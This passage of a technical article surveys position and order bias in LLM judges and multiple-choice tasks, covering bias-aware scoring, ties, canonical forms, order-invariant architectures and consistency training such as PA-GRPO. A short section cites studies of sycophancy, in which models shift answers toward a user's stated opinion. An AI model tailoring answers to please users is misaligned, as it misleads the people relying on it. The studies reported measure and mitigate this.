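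An order term can't recover information about quality from a judge that responds only to position. When DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B saw the same pairs in both orders, it picked the first answer in more than 99% of its judgments. In the separate test, its estimated sensitivity was zero even with the order term, so its verdicts held almost no information about quality.

Unbalanced orders are worse because they can change the ranking. On MT-Bench, a widely used set of chatbot conversations, Liu and colleagues' model ranked claude-v1 first without the order term and GPT-4 first with it. A ranking from 1,689 human votes also put GPT-4 first. Katoch, Selby and colleagues (2026), in *Accounting for Bias Enables Sustainable LLM Evaluation*, found a likely cause in their own analysis of MT-Bench. Answers from claude-v1 appeared second far more often than first, so any judge that favoured the second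 answer would have helped claude-v1.

Katoch and colleagues point out that more comparisons under such a protocol only narrow the confidence interval around a biased estimate, like the 0.09 that remains when X always comes first. They estimate that position slightly favours the second answer on average, but the interval (−0.253 to +0.076) includes zero. The effect varied considerably between judges (standard deviation 0.34), which is another reason to give each judge its own term.

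### DIAL

DIAL, a method from Cai and colleagues, gives each judge its own scores and its own order term. The researchers collected more than 410,000 judgments from 21 judges on three benchmarks, showing the judges every pair in both orders. They could then discard some judgments to imitate a developer who had barely randomized the order, and check the results against human votes that the model had not seen.

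In one of these tests, the researchers used five order-sensitive judges and kept only 5% of the comparisons in swapped order. A model that pooled all the judges and ignored order predicted the human votes much worse than it had with balanced data, while DIAL's predictions stayed about as accurate. Adding eight artificial judges that responded only to position made the pooled model even worse and also hurt a version of DIAL without the order terms, but the full version remained stable. A small share of swapped comparisons can therefore be enough to estimate the bias if it is roughly constant across questions.

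DIAL also estimates what the judges' corrected scores have in common and adjusts this shared part using human votes. With all 21 judges on Chatbot Arena, a collection of people's votes between chatbots, DIAL agreed well with the human ranking even when it used few votes. A model fitted to the votes alone needed 800 votes to give usable scores reliably. With fewer, it could fail, for instance because a chatbot that loses every comparison gets a score of minus infinity.

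Human votes mattered more when the judges supplied fewer judgments. With only 2,000 judgments, a version of DIAL that treated the judges' shared preferences as fixed hardly improved as the researchers added votes. The adaptive version, which lets the votes change those preferences, kept improving.

### Ties

Suppose two chatbots both answer "Paris" and the judge has to name the better answer. Swapping the answers leaves the prompt unchanged, so a deterministic judge must give the same reply after the swap. But equivariance requires "first" to become "second", so no reply that names a winner can satisfy both requirements. In symbols, g(x) = x here, so the reply has to satisfy f(x) = g′(f(x)). "Tie" does, because swapping the answers doesn't change its meaning.

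*An Axiomatic Theory of Tie-Breaking* (Feys, 2026) proves a general version that covers elections, sports leagues and chess tournaments. If the input has a symmetry that exchanges two options, no rule that treats the options alike can always produce a strict ranking. The options don't need to be identical. Suppose a judge prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, each time by 60% to 40%. Renaming A as B, B as C and C as A gives the same set of results, so the results give no reason to rank any one of the three first.

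A rule then has to leave the tie in place or use information from outside the input. Feys counts coin tosses, draws made before a tournament and alphabetical order as outside information. If two answers of equal quality differ in length, a judge could also break the tie by always choosing the shorter one. That would be deterministic and unaffected by order, but would reward a difference unrelated to quality.

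The same limit applies to neural networks with a symmetry built in. Xie and Smidt (2024) show in *Equivariant Symmetry Breaking Sets* that the output of an equivariant network must be at least as symmetric as its input. In their example, a network has to find the lowest point of the curve x⁴ − 2x² + 1, which is symmetric about zero. The curve is lowest at both x = 1 and x = −1, but a network that respects the symmetry can't output one rather than the other, so it returns their average, 0. This is wrong because the curve has a local peak at 0.

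Their remedy is to add a random input that determines which side the network chooses. Each run can then return 1 or −1, and the set of possible answers remains symmetric. Presenting the two "Paris" answers in random order works the same way. If the judge always replies "first", each chatbot wins half the time, although neither the judge nor the prompt distinguishes between them.

For a test score, reporting a tie is better than breaking it at random. Liu and colleagues count a tie as half a win for each side, which gives both chatbots the same expected score as a coin toss without the added noise. If 200 of 1,000 questions end in ties, deciding them by coin toss adds a standard deviation of about 7 wins, or 0.7 percentage points, to each chatbot's score. An application that can show the user only one of two equally good replies can't report a tie, but it can choose at random to avoid favouring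 either.

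## Fixing one form by convention or hiding the feature

With a random order, each verdict depends on which order is drawn. A developer who wants the same verdict every time from a single model call can convert every input into one agreed form, called the canonical form, before the model reads it. Dym, Lawrence and Siegel (2024), in *Equivariant Frames and the Impossibility of Continuous Canonicalization*, define the conversion as a function h such that h(g(x)) = h(x) for every change g, and h(x) belongs to the orbit of x. The model then computes f(h(x)), which is the same whichever form the user typed. This works whether the model produces an essay or a score, because no outputs have to be averaged.

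The model is still biased towards the chosen form, so the judge picks X with probability 0.9 if the convention puts X first and 0.3 if it puts Y first.

### Sorting the options

Sorting the options alphabetically takes only a few lines of code, but it loses any information in their original order and can move an option like "none of the above" away from the end of the list.

Sorting answers by their text turns the judge's position bias into a bias towards certain words, just as sorting by author favoured Adams over Young. If the judge favours the first answer, a chatbot trained on its verdicts could learn to open with words from early in the alphabet. A developer can avoid this by sorting on a hash, a number that a program computes from the text in a way that looks random. The same two answers then always appear in the same order, but the order has nothing to do with their wording or quality.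 Over many questions the bias roughly cancels, as it does with random draws, although each verdict still contains it.

### Standard units and ratios

Converting every length to metres is exact, and a program can do it without a language model. It also helps models that compare quantities by rules of thumb. But converting units loses the precision implied by a phrase like "365 days", and the chosen unit can produce numbers that a model handles badly. A hair is about 0.0001 metres wide, so a model that makes mistakes with small decimals will now be prone to them on every question that involves a hair's width.

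A developer can avoid units altogether by giving the model ratios. *Dimensionless machine learning* (Villar, Yao and colleagues, 2022) uses dimensional analysis, the study of how units limit the possible relations between quantities, to turn a task's inputs into numbers without units. The model predicts from those numbers alone, so it is exactly equivariant to changes of unit.

Suppose a ramp rises 0.5 metres over a horizontal distance of 6 metres. In feet, it rises 1.64 over 19.69. Both give a slope of 1/12, so a model that receives only the slope can't be affected by the unit. If the task is to choose the ramp's horizontal length, the model can output the ratio of length to rise, 12, and a program multiplies it by the rise in the user's unit to get 6 metres or 19.7 feet.

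The ratio leaves out the ramp's size. A ramp that rises 5 metres over 60 also has a slope of 1/12, but it is much harder to climb in a wheelchair. To keep that information, the developer has to add another length, such as the longest ramp the user can manage, and divide by it. Everyday questions often omit quantities that matter, which physics problems usually include.

A choice of convention remains here, since the slope could be written as 1/12, as 12 or as the square of either. A model that performs better with 12 than with 0.083 would still depend on that choice. *Dimensionally Consistent Learning with Buckingham Pi* (2022) points out that the standard theorem for finding such ratios doesn't give a unique answer, and uses data to look for the most physically meaningful ones.

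### Translating everything into English

Pivot translation, as *Cross-lingual Collapse* (2025) describes it, means translating a question into English, solving it in English and translating the solution back. This lets a model use the language in which it often reasons best, and can make answers more alike across languages. *Actions Speak Louder than Words* (2026) tested this with agents that could call a translation tool. The agents used it more than any other tool on every benchmark adapted from existing tasks. Removing it lowered agreement between languages, and the drop was larger for models that had relied on it more. However, the agreement in a model's behaviour across languages didn't predict its accuracy.

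In several tests, translating prompts into English lowered accuracy or helped only a little. In *When Language Shapes Thought* (2025), GPT and Gemini models answered factual questions better in the original language than in English, for every language tested. *CulturALL* (2026), a benchmark of tasks set in particular cultures, reports 36.40% accuracy with English translations, 8.08% lower than with the original prompts. *MSQA* (2026) reports modest gains from translation, but its questions came from local sources, and a search found direct English evidence for only 43 of the 913 non-English questions. These benchmarks favour local knowledge, so translation may work better on other tasks, such as arithmetic.

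Some questions can't be converted. The annotators for *MultiNRC* (2025) could not reliably translate riddles, wordplay or questions about features of a particular language, so they left these out of the English version.

Translation into English also doesn't produce a canonical form in the strict sense. The German and Finnish versions of a question will usually become two slightly different English sentences, so h(g(x)) and h(x) differ, and the model is still sensitive to wording.

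The English form also has its own bias. A German user who asks for the ambulance number may get 911 if the translation drops the signs that the user is in Germany. *Typological Feature Induction as a Benchmark for Inductive Metalinguistic Reasoning* (2026) measured a related effect by asking models to work out a disguised language's grammar from sentences paired with translations. When the translations were in Japanese, a verb-final language, Gemma 4 wrongly classed 74% of the languages that aren't verb-final as verb-final, compared with 15% without translations. That task is far from answering a translated question, but the result suggests that a model can confuse features of the pivot language with features of the original.

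### Rewriting a leading question

A program can rewrite "This paper is good, right?" as "How good is this paper?" before the model answers. Some people already do this by hand. In *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026), a ChatGPT user recommends asking for the benefits and drawbacks of bananas, so that the model can't guess which answer the user hopes for. That is a user's impression, but *This Is a Good Paper, Right?* (2026) cites some experimental support, a finding that sycophancy rises as a user moves from asking a question to making a statement to expressing a conviction.

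Rewriting removes the user's opinion from the prompt, which is an advantage over telling the model to ignore it. *SWAY* (2026) found that instructions to ignore the opinion worked least well when the user sounded most committed. Having the model reason through the opposite assumption brought sycophancy close to zero in most models, though Claude Haiku overcorrected on some questions.

The rewriter can delete too much. Shortening "My doctor said this mole is harmless, so I can ignore it, right?" to "Is this mole harmless?" removes the leading phrase, but also the medical fact that a doctor called the mole harmless. The rewriter can remove the leading phrase, but it still has to word the question somehow. "Is this mole harmless?" names only one of the two answers, and "Is this mole harmless or dangerous?" puts one before the other.

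### Small changes that cause large jumps

A canonical form can also make a model unstable. Suppose the judge compares two flats by rent and floor area, and a program lists the cheaper one first. Flat X costs $1,000 a month and has 90 square metres, while flat Y costs $1,001 and has 40 square metres. X comes first, so the judge picks it with probability 0.9. If X's rent rises by $2, Y comes first and the probability that the judge picks X falls to 0.3, although the flats have hardly changed.

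No sorting rule can prevent this in general. Dym and colleagues prove that if a list has at least two items and each item consists of at least two numbers, no canonical order is continuous. Under a continuous rule, small enough changes to the input cause only small changes to the canonical form. They prove a similar result for rotating a set of points, such as two or more points in a plane.

Any rule that orders two points by their positions alone must jump somewhere. Suppose two dots sit at opposite ends of a rod, one at 12 o'clock and one at 6. The rule has to list one of them first, say, the one at 12. As the rod turns slowly through half a circle, the dots never meet, so the rule can't switch their order without a jump. If it never jumps, it still lists the same dot first when that dot reaches 6. But the pair of positions is now the same as at the start, so the rule must list the dot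 at 12 first, which is a contradiction.

Sorting a list of single numbers avoids the problem because it is continuous. Two points on a line can't change places without meeting, and swapping them when they meet changes nothing.

The theorem is about lists of numbers and doesn't apply directly to text, because one word can't change gradually into another. But sorting answers alphabetically has a similar weakness. Changing the first word of an answer from "A" to "The" can move it from first place to last.

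### Weighted averages over several forms

For lists like these, Dym and colleagues prove that averaging over forms with equal weights is guaranteed to restore continuity only if the average covers all n! orders. They fix this by letting the weights depend on the input, so that an order's weight shrinks to zero as the items approach a tie.

One version sorts the items in several ways and weights each order by the smallest gap between items on that measure. The flats differ by $1 in rent and 50 square metres in area. Sorting by rent therefore gets a weight of 1/51, and sorting by area gets 50/51. If the smaller flat comes first when sorting by area, X is second there, and its probability is

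$$\frac{1}{51}\times 0.9 + \frac{50}{51}\times 0.3 \approx 0.31.$$

As X's rent approaches Y's, the weight on the rent order goes to zero and the result moves smoothly to 0.30. It stays there after the rents cross, because Y then comes first in both orders.

This fixes the jump but not the position bias, since full averaging would give 0.6. The weights also depend on a convention. If the program measured rent in cents, the gap would be 100 instead of 1, and the rent order would get two thirds of the weight.

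For n distinct items with d numbers each, sorting along (n − 1)d directions gives enough orders. For ten points in a plane, that is 18 directions, far fewer than the 10! possible orders. More directions are needed if items can coincide.

Dym and colleagues tested weighted averaging on handwritten digits, each turned into 100 points in random order. A small network classified 25.5% of the digits correctly when the points were left in random order, and 85.6% when a program sorted them from left to right. Weighted averaging scored about 75% with one sampled order, 86% with five and 88% to 89% with 25. It beat sorting only slightly, and needed several runs of the network to do so.

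### Searching for a familiar form

A developer can also search the orbit for the form that looks most like the model's training data, instead of fixing a rule. Lindner, Schmidt and colleagues did this in *Zero-Shot Test-Time Canonicalization using Out-of-Distribution Scoring* (2026) for images that had been turned, stretched or skewed. On one set of rotated objects, the search raised the accuracy of ResNet-50, an image classifier, from 48.0% to 60.7% without retraining.

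A search for the most familiar form can choose the wrong one. It can leave an upside-down 6 as it is, because the image already looks like an ordinary 9. The search also lowered accuracy on images that were already upright. Lindner and colleagues recovered most of this loss by converting only images that looked sufficiently unusual. However, two versions of an image can both look normal enough to be left unconverted, and the classifier may still label them differently.

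### Models that process options as a set

Most language models get information about order from position codes and from the causal mask, which hides later tokens from earlier ones. Changing both can hide the order of the options from the model, so that no order has to be chosen. Egressy and Stühmer (2025), in *Set-LLM*, do this in four steps:

1. They remove the ordinary position codes.
2. They remove the causal mask within the prompt, so every prompt token can attend to every other. At this point the model has no information about word order at all.
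3. They add new position codes that number the tokens of every option from the same starting point. If the question ends at position 5, every option starts at 6.
4. They block attention between tokens in different options.

The last step keeps each option's words together. Without it, the model could not distinguish "Paris is great, London is awful" from "Paris is awful, London is great", because "great" and "awful" have the same position number in both.

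Egressy and Stühmer prove that the resulting model gives the same output for every order of the options. When two options swap places, each token keeps its position number and can attend to the same tokens as before, so its activations move with it unchanged. Tokens after the options combine information from them through a weighted sum, which doesn't depend on the order of its terms. The proof assumes exact arithmetic. Computers round their results, and the rounding can depend on the order of the calculation, so the researchers had to run the tests at 32-bit precision. They also removed labels such as A and B, which would make the output depend on the order again.

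The model needs training to work with these changes. Egressy and Stühmer fine-tuned five models on four multiple-choice datasets. The table shows percent accuracy on ARC-Challenge. "Worst order" counts a question as correct only if the ordinary model gets it right in all orders, and "vote" takes the most common answer over all orders.

| Model | Ordinary, random order | Ordinary, worst order | Ordinary, vote | Set-LLM, any order |
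|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B | 56 | 27 | 60 | 65 |
| Gemma 7B | 84 | 64 | 86 | 83 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 54 | 22 | 57 | 59 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 74 | 53 | 76 | 76 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 83 | 65 | 85 | 84 |

Across all datasets, Set-LLM beat the ordinary model with random ordering in 18 of 20 cases and beat the vote in 16. Hiding the order explains only part of this advantage, because removing the causal mask while keeping ordinary position codes had already raised Gemma 2B's accuracy on ARC-Challenge from 56% to 61%.

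Set-LLM's main advantage over voting is speed. With Gemma 2B, Set-LLM took 365 seconds on the ARC-Challenge test, compared with 358 for one run of the ordinary model and 8,621 for voting. But the developer needs access to the model's weights, and these tests used small models. More recently, *Permutation-Robust Decision Modeling with Candidate-Independent Block-Causal Attention* (2026) applies a similar design to models that score candidate actions, and *Reducing Permutation Sensitivity in Multimodal Large Language Models via Shared Positions* (2026) applies one to models that also take images as input.

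### Set-based prompting

McIlroy-Young, Olson and colleagues had earlier made similar changes to trained models without retraining them (*Order-Independence Without Fine Tuning*, 2024). Their method, set-based prompting, also gives the options parallel position codes and blocks attention between them, but keeps the causal mask elsewhere. They prove that the output can't depend on the order of the options.

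This takes the model outside its training distribution. In ordinary text, each position holds one token, but under set-based prompting, a token after the options can attend to four different tokens that all have position 6. The model also gets less information from the options, because it can no longer process the second in light of the first.

Set-based prompting often reduced accuracy only modestly on short questions. For all but one of the models that McIlroy-Young and colleagues tested on CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday reasoning questions, accuracy stayed within the range produced by two ordinary orders. On MMLU, though, Llama 3 did as badly as in its worst order. The method did much worse on long lists. In *RoToR*, Yoon, Ahn and colleagues (2025) gave Llama 3.1 8B a question and several documents, one of which held the answer. With set-based prompting, the model scored 42.5% with 10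 documents and 14.1% with 30, while the unmodified model stayed above 50% both times.

Yoon and colleagues' own method, RoToR, lets the documents attend to one another. It sorts them into one fixed order, treats that order as a circle, and processes each document as if it came last. RoToR scored about 59% with 30 documents, but its fixed order is again a canonical form and brings back some of the bias. Reversing the alphabetical order lowered the score by about 1.5 points. With Qwen1.5-7B, sorting by relevance instead of alphabetically raised the score by about 5 points in most cases.

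Fine-tuning on prompts in the set format makes them familiar to the model. Brown and McIlroy (2025), in *Order Independence With Finetuning*, trained Llama-2-7b this way on MMLU with the loss

$$L = \max\big(0,\; m - (p - n_{\max})\big),$$

where p is the average log-probability per token of the correct answer, n_max is the highest such value among the wrong answers, and m is the margin by which p should win. Accuracy under set-based prompting rose on MMLU and also on two datasets that the model had not trained on. It rose more than after the same training on ordinary prompts, so practice with multiple-choice questions doesn't explain all of the gain. The usual loss, which only raises the probability of the correct answer, made accuracy worse. The model's ability to predict ordinary text barely changed.

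### Undoing a shuffle inside the model

An unmodified model could in principle become invariant by sorting the options internally before comparing them. *The Impossibility of Inverse Permutation Learning in Transformer Models* (Alur, Hays and colleagues, 2025) studies an easier task, in which the model receives a shuffled list and the permutation that shuffled it, and has to restore the original. The paper proves that for any number of layers, any weights and any permutation that moves at least one item, the model fails to restore some list.

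The proof depends on the causal mask. To turn C, A, B back into A, B, C, the model has to put A in the first position, but the activations there can contain information only about C and whatever came before it. Restoring a shuffled order always requires moving some item to an earlier position.

The theorem covers a simplified transformer with causally masked attention layers but none of the other processing blocks in real models. The transformer receives the permutation as a table of zeros and ones, next to the shuffled list. It must write the whole restored list, in order, into one block of its activations at the existing positions. Real models can answer a question without doing this, so the theorem doesn't prove that they can't become invariant to order.

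Alur and colleagues describe two ways around the limit. Without the causal mask, two layers are enough. In an experiment with lists of ten items, removing the mask cut the error from 2.5, the level expected from guessing, to 0.00015. Two layers are also enough with the mask if blank tokens are added after the list, because those positions can use information from every item. Alur and colleagues suggest that this may be part of why models do better when they write out their reasoning, even if the extra tokens mean nothing. Both results show that suitable weights exist, but they don't show that training on ordinary text would produce them.

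### Why framing and persona have no such design

These designs work because a transformer stores the order of the options separately from their words. An engineer can change the position codes and the mask without removing any of the options' words. Units are partly separable too, since a program can divide one length by another to cancel the unit.

Framing can't be removed as a separate component, because the difference between "90% survive" and "10% die" lies in the words themselves, and a model that couldn't process those words couldn't answer the question. The designs also need someone to mark where each option begins and ends, which isn't possible when signs of a user's persona are spread over spelling, vocabulary and choice of topic.

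Hiding a description of the user can do harm, even when the description appears in only one place, because the same words may be irrelevant to one choice and essential to another. This happened in Ren and colleagues' tests with attitudes to risk. The order of items in a true set is easier to hide because it is irrelevant to every question.

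## Training agreement when the right answer is known

Training can make a model less sensitive to order without a redesign, and this is easiest when every training question has a known correct answer. If X is the better answer, the judge should pick X in both orders, so X can be the target for both and neither order has to be the reference. A judge that always picked the better answer would be invariant, but real judges make mistakes, and they make more of them in some orders than in others. Training methods differ mainly in whether they treat the orders of a question as separate examples or link them.

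### Shuffling the options

The simplest method puts the options in a new random order whenever the model trains on a question. The objective is

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\,\mathbb{E}_{\sigma}\big[L(\theta;\sigma(x),y)\big],$$

where x is the question, y is the correct answer, σ is a random order of the options and L is the model's loss on that order. This averages the losses on single orders, not the model's outputs.

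Khan and L (2026), in *Maya a1*, separated the effect of shuffling from the effect of extra training data. Reordering the options changed the answers of Laya, a small decision model that scores the listed options without writing text, on 25.8% of 951 questions. Fine-tuning on 2,818 examples with the options in a fixed order reduced this to 11.4%, and fine-tuning on the same examples with the options shuffled reduced it to 7.2%. Most of the improvement therefore came from learning the task, and shuffling contributed the other 4.2 percentage points. Accuracy was almost the same with and without shuffling. A language model wrote and labelled the training and test questions, so the gain from fine-tuning may be smaller on other data. Training on the same examples with a layout that hides the order reduced the share of changed answers to 0.5%.

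Liu and colleagues found a smaller benefit from shuffling in their comparison of decision models. Their baseline's average accuracy was 10.4 points higher than the share of questions it got right in every order tested. Training for four passes through the data, with new orders each time, narrowed this gap only to 9.5 points and lowered average accuracy on unfamiliar datasets from 59.5% to 57.1%. Four passes with the same orders widened the gap to 14.2 points. Shuffling worked better than repeating the same orders, but the extra passes seem to have caused overfitting that cancelled most of the gain.

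Some developers include both orders of every pair in the training data. Xu, Zhou and colleagues (2025) point out in *J4R* that training still treats the two orders as unrelated examples, so the model gets no signal that they are the same question.

### Copying a teacher's average

An early method links the orders by giving them a shared target. Liusie, Fathullah and Gales (2024), in *Teacher-Student Training for Debiasing*, had a teacher model answer each question in every order and averaged its probabilities. They then trained a smaller student, which reads only one order, to match the average:

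$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{x,\sigma}\big[\mathrm{KL}\big(\bar p(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,p_\theta(\cdot\mid\sigma(x))\big)\big]$$

The KL divergence measures how far the student's probabilities p_θ are from the teacher's average p̄, and it is zero when they match. With the example judge as the teacher, the target for X is 0.6 in both orders. A student that copied the judge's 0.9 and 0.3 would have divergences of 0.31 and 0.19. Both divergences are zero only if the student gives 0.6 in both orders. The method doesn't use correct answers, so the student also learns any mistakes that remain in the average.

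A four-option question takes 24 teacher calls during training, one for each order of the options, but the trained student needs only one call. If the teacher returns only text, the developer can estimate the average from its replies to random orders. In Liusie and colleagues' tests, using more than 32 replies per question brought little improvement.

The method worked well for judging which of two summaries was more coherent. The teacher was right 61.6% of the time when it saw the summaries in a single order and 68.9% of the time when its answers to both orders were averaged. A student with 330 million parameters was right 65.1% of the time. On a scale from 0 to 1, the teacher's answers to the two orders typically differed by 0.42, and the student's by 0.04.

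Reading comprehension was harder. One student with 110 million parameters scored 26.9% on four-option questions, about the same as guessing, yet its answers to different orders of the options were only 0.05 apart, so it had become almost invariant without learning to answer the questions. Students did much better when they also received one of the teacher's ordinary answers as a hint. The best reached 68.1%, close to the averaged teacher's 68.3%, but its distance between orders was 0.25, probably because the hint depended on the order. Liusie and colleagues tested students only on tasks those students had trained on.

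### Training on the worst order

A low average loss can hide one bad order. Chen, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *PEARL*, train on the hardest order they can find, which approximates the objective

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\big[\max_\sigma L(\theta;\sigma(x),y)\big].$$

If X is correct, the example judge's loss is 0.11 when X comes first and 1.20 when Y comes first. Training on shuffled orders lowers the average of the two losses, while training with PEARL's objective mainly lowers the larger one, until the other order has the higher loss.

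PEARL reorders the worked examples in a prompt, not the answer options. Trying every order would take too long, so a second, smaller network proposes one that is hard for the language model. For each pair of examples, it scores how much harder the task would become if the two changed places, then converts these scores into probabilities and samples an order. The small network is trained to raise the language model's loss, while the language model is trained to lower it. A penalty keeps the small network from proposing a blend of several orders instead of a single one. The developer discards the small network after training.

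The table shows Llama 3 8B's average score over all orders and its score in the worst order, on four tasks that weren't in the training data.

| Worked examples | Ordinary training, average / worst | Shuffling, average / worst | PEARL, average / worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 57.3 / 49.4 | 57.5 / 48.6 | 62.9 / 56.4 |
| 3 | 57.8 / 38.3 | 56.1 / 39.7 | 63.1 / 46.9 |
| 4 | 59.7 / 30.6 | 57.7 / 31.8 | 63.1 / 39.6 |

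Shuffling barely changed the worst-order score, while PEARL raised both the worst-order and average scores. But PEARL didn't make the model invariant. With four worked examples, the worst order scored 23.5 points below the average, compared with 29.1 after ordinary training. Chen and colleagues also found that training with five worked examples raised worst-order scores by 24% to 40% on longer prompts, with up to 64 examples.

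### Rewarding answers across orders

The fourth method uses reinforcement learning, in which the model produces its own replies and the good ones are rewarded. A common version, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), samples several replies to a prompt, scores them, and makes those that score above the group's average more likely. *J1* (2025) used GRPO to train judges, with a reward of 1 only when the judge was right in both orders. If its replies in the two orders were independent, the example judge would earn this reward 27% of the time.

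Zheng, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Selection Bias in Large Language Models via Permutation-Aware GRPO*, developed a fuller version, PA-GRPO. For each training question, it works as follows:

1. It writes the question in several orders. A pair of answers appears in both orders. Four options appear in the four cyclic shifts (ABCD, BCDA and so on) and one reversal (DCBA).
2. The model gives eight replies to each order, or 16 for a pair and 40 for a four-option question.
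3. A program maps each letter back to the option it stood for.
4. Each reply gets a reward of r = r_correct + λ r_agree, plus small terms for length and format. The first part is +1 for a correct choice and −1 for a wrong one. The second is +1 for agreement and −1 for disagreement, and λ sets its weight, normally 1.
5. The program compares each reward with the mean over all the replies to all the orders:

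$$A = \frac{r-\mu_G}{\sigma_G}$$

Here μ_G and σ_G are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards in the whole group. Training makes replies with a positive A more likely and replies with a negative A less likely, and limits how much the model can change.

The definition of agreement depends on the type of question. For a pair, the program matches each reply in one order with a reply in the other and checks whether both choose the same answer. For four options, a reply agrees if it chooses the most common answer among all 40 replies. If two answers tie for most common, every reply gets −1.

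Comparing rewards across the whole group matters most for a strongly biased model. Suppose a judge is choosing between answers X and Y, X is correct, and the judge always picks the answer that comes first. Every reply is right when X comes first and wrong when Y comes first. Ordinary GRPO compares replies only within one order, where they all have the same reward, so the judge learns nothing. When the mean is taken over both orders, the wrong replies fall below it and training discourages them.

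The agreement reward directs more of the training to the weaker order. With λ = 1, a pair of matched replies has these rewards:

| This reply | Matched reply in the other order | Reward for this reply |
|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 2 |
| Right | Wrong | 0 |
| Wrong | Right | −2 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 0 |

If the judge is right in the other order with probability q, a right reply earns on average 4q more than a wrong one. For the example judge, the difference is 1.2 when X comes first and 3.6 when Y comes first, where it needs to improve. Without the agreement reward, the difference would be 2 in both orders. *J1*'s reward gives differences of 0.3 and 0.9, the same 1:3 ratio.

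However, replies also get the agreement reward when they agree on a wrong answer. Suppose most of the 40 replies to a four-option question make the same mistake. A correct reply then gets 1 − 1 = 0, and a reply with the common mistake gets −1 + 1 = 0, so training doesn't favor the correct one. With λ = 2, the correct reply would get −1 and the mistake 1, so training would reinforce the mistake. When Zheng and colleagues tried λ = 2, accuracy fell on all seven of their benchmarks, by 0.3 to 1.5 points. *Towards Order Fairness* (2026) describes a method that rewards questions whose answers stay the same across orders but gives a low score to those whose answers are consistently wrong.

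### Results on Llama-3.1-8B

Zheng and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B on pairs of chatbot answers and on MMLU questions, keeping only those that the model had answered inconsistently before this training. They tested it on other datasets, with the answers in every possible order. The table shows the consistency of the model's choices, in percent. For the first four benchmarks, which use pairs, this is the share of pairs for which the model made the same choice in both orders. For the last three, it is the average share of the 24 orders in which the model gave its most common answer.

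| Benchmark | Untrained, immediate answer | Untrained, with reasoning | Ordinary GRPO | GRPO + agreement reward | GRPO + group mean | PA-GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench | 25.2 | 68.2 | 80.6 | 83.1 | 84.2 | 88.0 |
| JudgeBench | 34.8 | 48.5 | 56.1 | 56.5 | 55.4 | 58.3 |
| PreferenceBench | 22.6 | 61.3 | 85.1 | 85.9 | 86.4 | 87.2 |
| RewardBench | 31.5 | 76.2 | 76.9 | 79.0 | 78.7 | 82.7 |
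| GPQA | 40.0 | 53.9 | 55.6 | 56.4 | 57.1 | 57.2 |
| ARC-Challenge | 82.5 | 84.2 | 92.1 | 92.3 | 92.3 | 92.9 |
| TinyMMLU | 68.9 | 74.3 | 77.9 | 78.8 | 79.4 | 81.9 |

PA-GRPO's new parts account for only 7.4 points of the rise in agreement on MT-Bench from 25.2% to 88.0%. The untrained model agreed with itself 25.2% of the time when it answered immediately and 68.2% when it reasoned step by step first. Ordinary GRPO, which trained on the same reordered prompts as separate examples, reached 80.6%. PA-GRPO, which links the orders, reached 88.0% with reasoning. Across the seven benchmarks, linking the orders added an average of 3.4 points. The PA-GRPO model doesn't depend on reasoning, since it still agreed with itself 85.5% of the time on MT-Bench when it answered immediately.

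The agreement reward alone added 2.5 points to ordinary GRPO on MT-Bench, and the group mean alone added 3.6. On JudgeBench, the group mean alone slightly lowered agreement.

The *J4R* experiments raise more doubt about using the group mean alone. Xu and colleagues trained a different judge with 7 billion parameters, whose agreement on JudgeBench started at 68.9%. Ordinary GRPO raised it to 73.4%, while the group mean alone raised it only to 69.4%. Combining the group mean with a comparison within each order raised it to 81.1%.

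They attribute this to the group mean giving too little credit to good replies in the order where the judge does worse. Suppose the example judge gives ten replies per order, with nine right when X comes first and three right when Y comes first, and the only reward is +1 for a right reply or −1 for a wrong one. When Y comes first, a right reply has an A of 1.53 compared with the replies in that order, but only 0.82 compared with the whole group. Using both comparisons keeps the credit for an unusually good reply while still linking the orders. Zheng and colleagues used other models and data, which may explain why the group mean alone worked better for them.

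Zheng and colleagues also trained with all 24 orders of four options, which took nearly five times as much computation as training with five. The share of TinyMMLU questions where the most common answer was correct rose from 75% to 77%, a difference of only two questions because TinyMMLU has 100. The tests always covered all 24 orders, so training with five seems to be enough for most of the improvement to carry over to the rest.

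In Zheng and colleagues' experiments, PA-GRPO matched or beat ordinary GRPO's accuracy in most cases, but higher agreement sometimes came with lower accuracy. With Qwen3-8B on RewardBench, PA-GRPO had higher agreement than ordinary GRPO (88.9% against 86.7%) but lower accuracy (84.4% against 86.8%). With Qwen3-32B on JudgeBench, its agreement was also higher (75.2% against 74.2%), but it judged fewer pairs correctly in both orders (43.4% against 45.1%). Llama's accuracy on RewardBench was 2.7 points below that of the best competing method.

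### Separating letters from positions

Swapping two answers usually changes both their positions and their letters, so Zheng and colleagues tested the trained Llama model on each change separately. One test swapped the letters and left the answers in place. The other swapped the answers along with their letters, so that B could come before A. The table shows the percentage of cases in which the model's choices agreed.

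| Benchmark | Only letters change | Only order changes | Both change, as in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench | 92.2 | 85.1 | 88.0 |
| JudgeBench | 79.0 | 45.5 | 58.3 |
| PreferenceBench | 62.8 | 66.9 | 87.2 |
| RewardBench | 87.5 | 82.0 | 82.7 |

A judge that always picked the first answer would score 100% when only the letters change and 0% when only the order changes. One that always picked A would score 0% and 100%, and one that chose at random would score about 50% on both. After training, the model scores 79.0% on JudgeBench when only the letters change and 45.5% when only the order changes, which suggests that position still determines many of its verdicts there.

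On PreferenceBench, by contrast, the model is fairly stable when letters and order change together but much less stable when either changes alone, possibly because two preferences cancel out. Suppose a judge adds 1 to the log-odds of the answer with the letter A and 1 to those of the answer that comes second. In an ordinary prompt, A comes first, so each answer gets one bonus and swapping the answers has no effect. If B comes first, A gets both bonuses. PA-GRPO trains only on ordinary prompts, where cancelling the two preferences works as well as removing them.

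Prompts that list B before A may also be unfamiliar to the model. The test can't distinguish these explanations, and because Zheng and colleagues ran it only on the trained model, it can't show how much training changed either preference. But it shows that agreement on the changes used in training doesn't guarantee agreement when only the letters or only the positions change.

A developer who needs invariance to both order and letters could add prompts to the training group that change only the order or only the letters. A pair of answers would then take four prompts. Four answers have 576 combinations (24 orders × 24 ways to assign the letters), so training would have to use a sample of them.

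## Training agreement when no right answer is given

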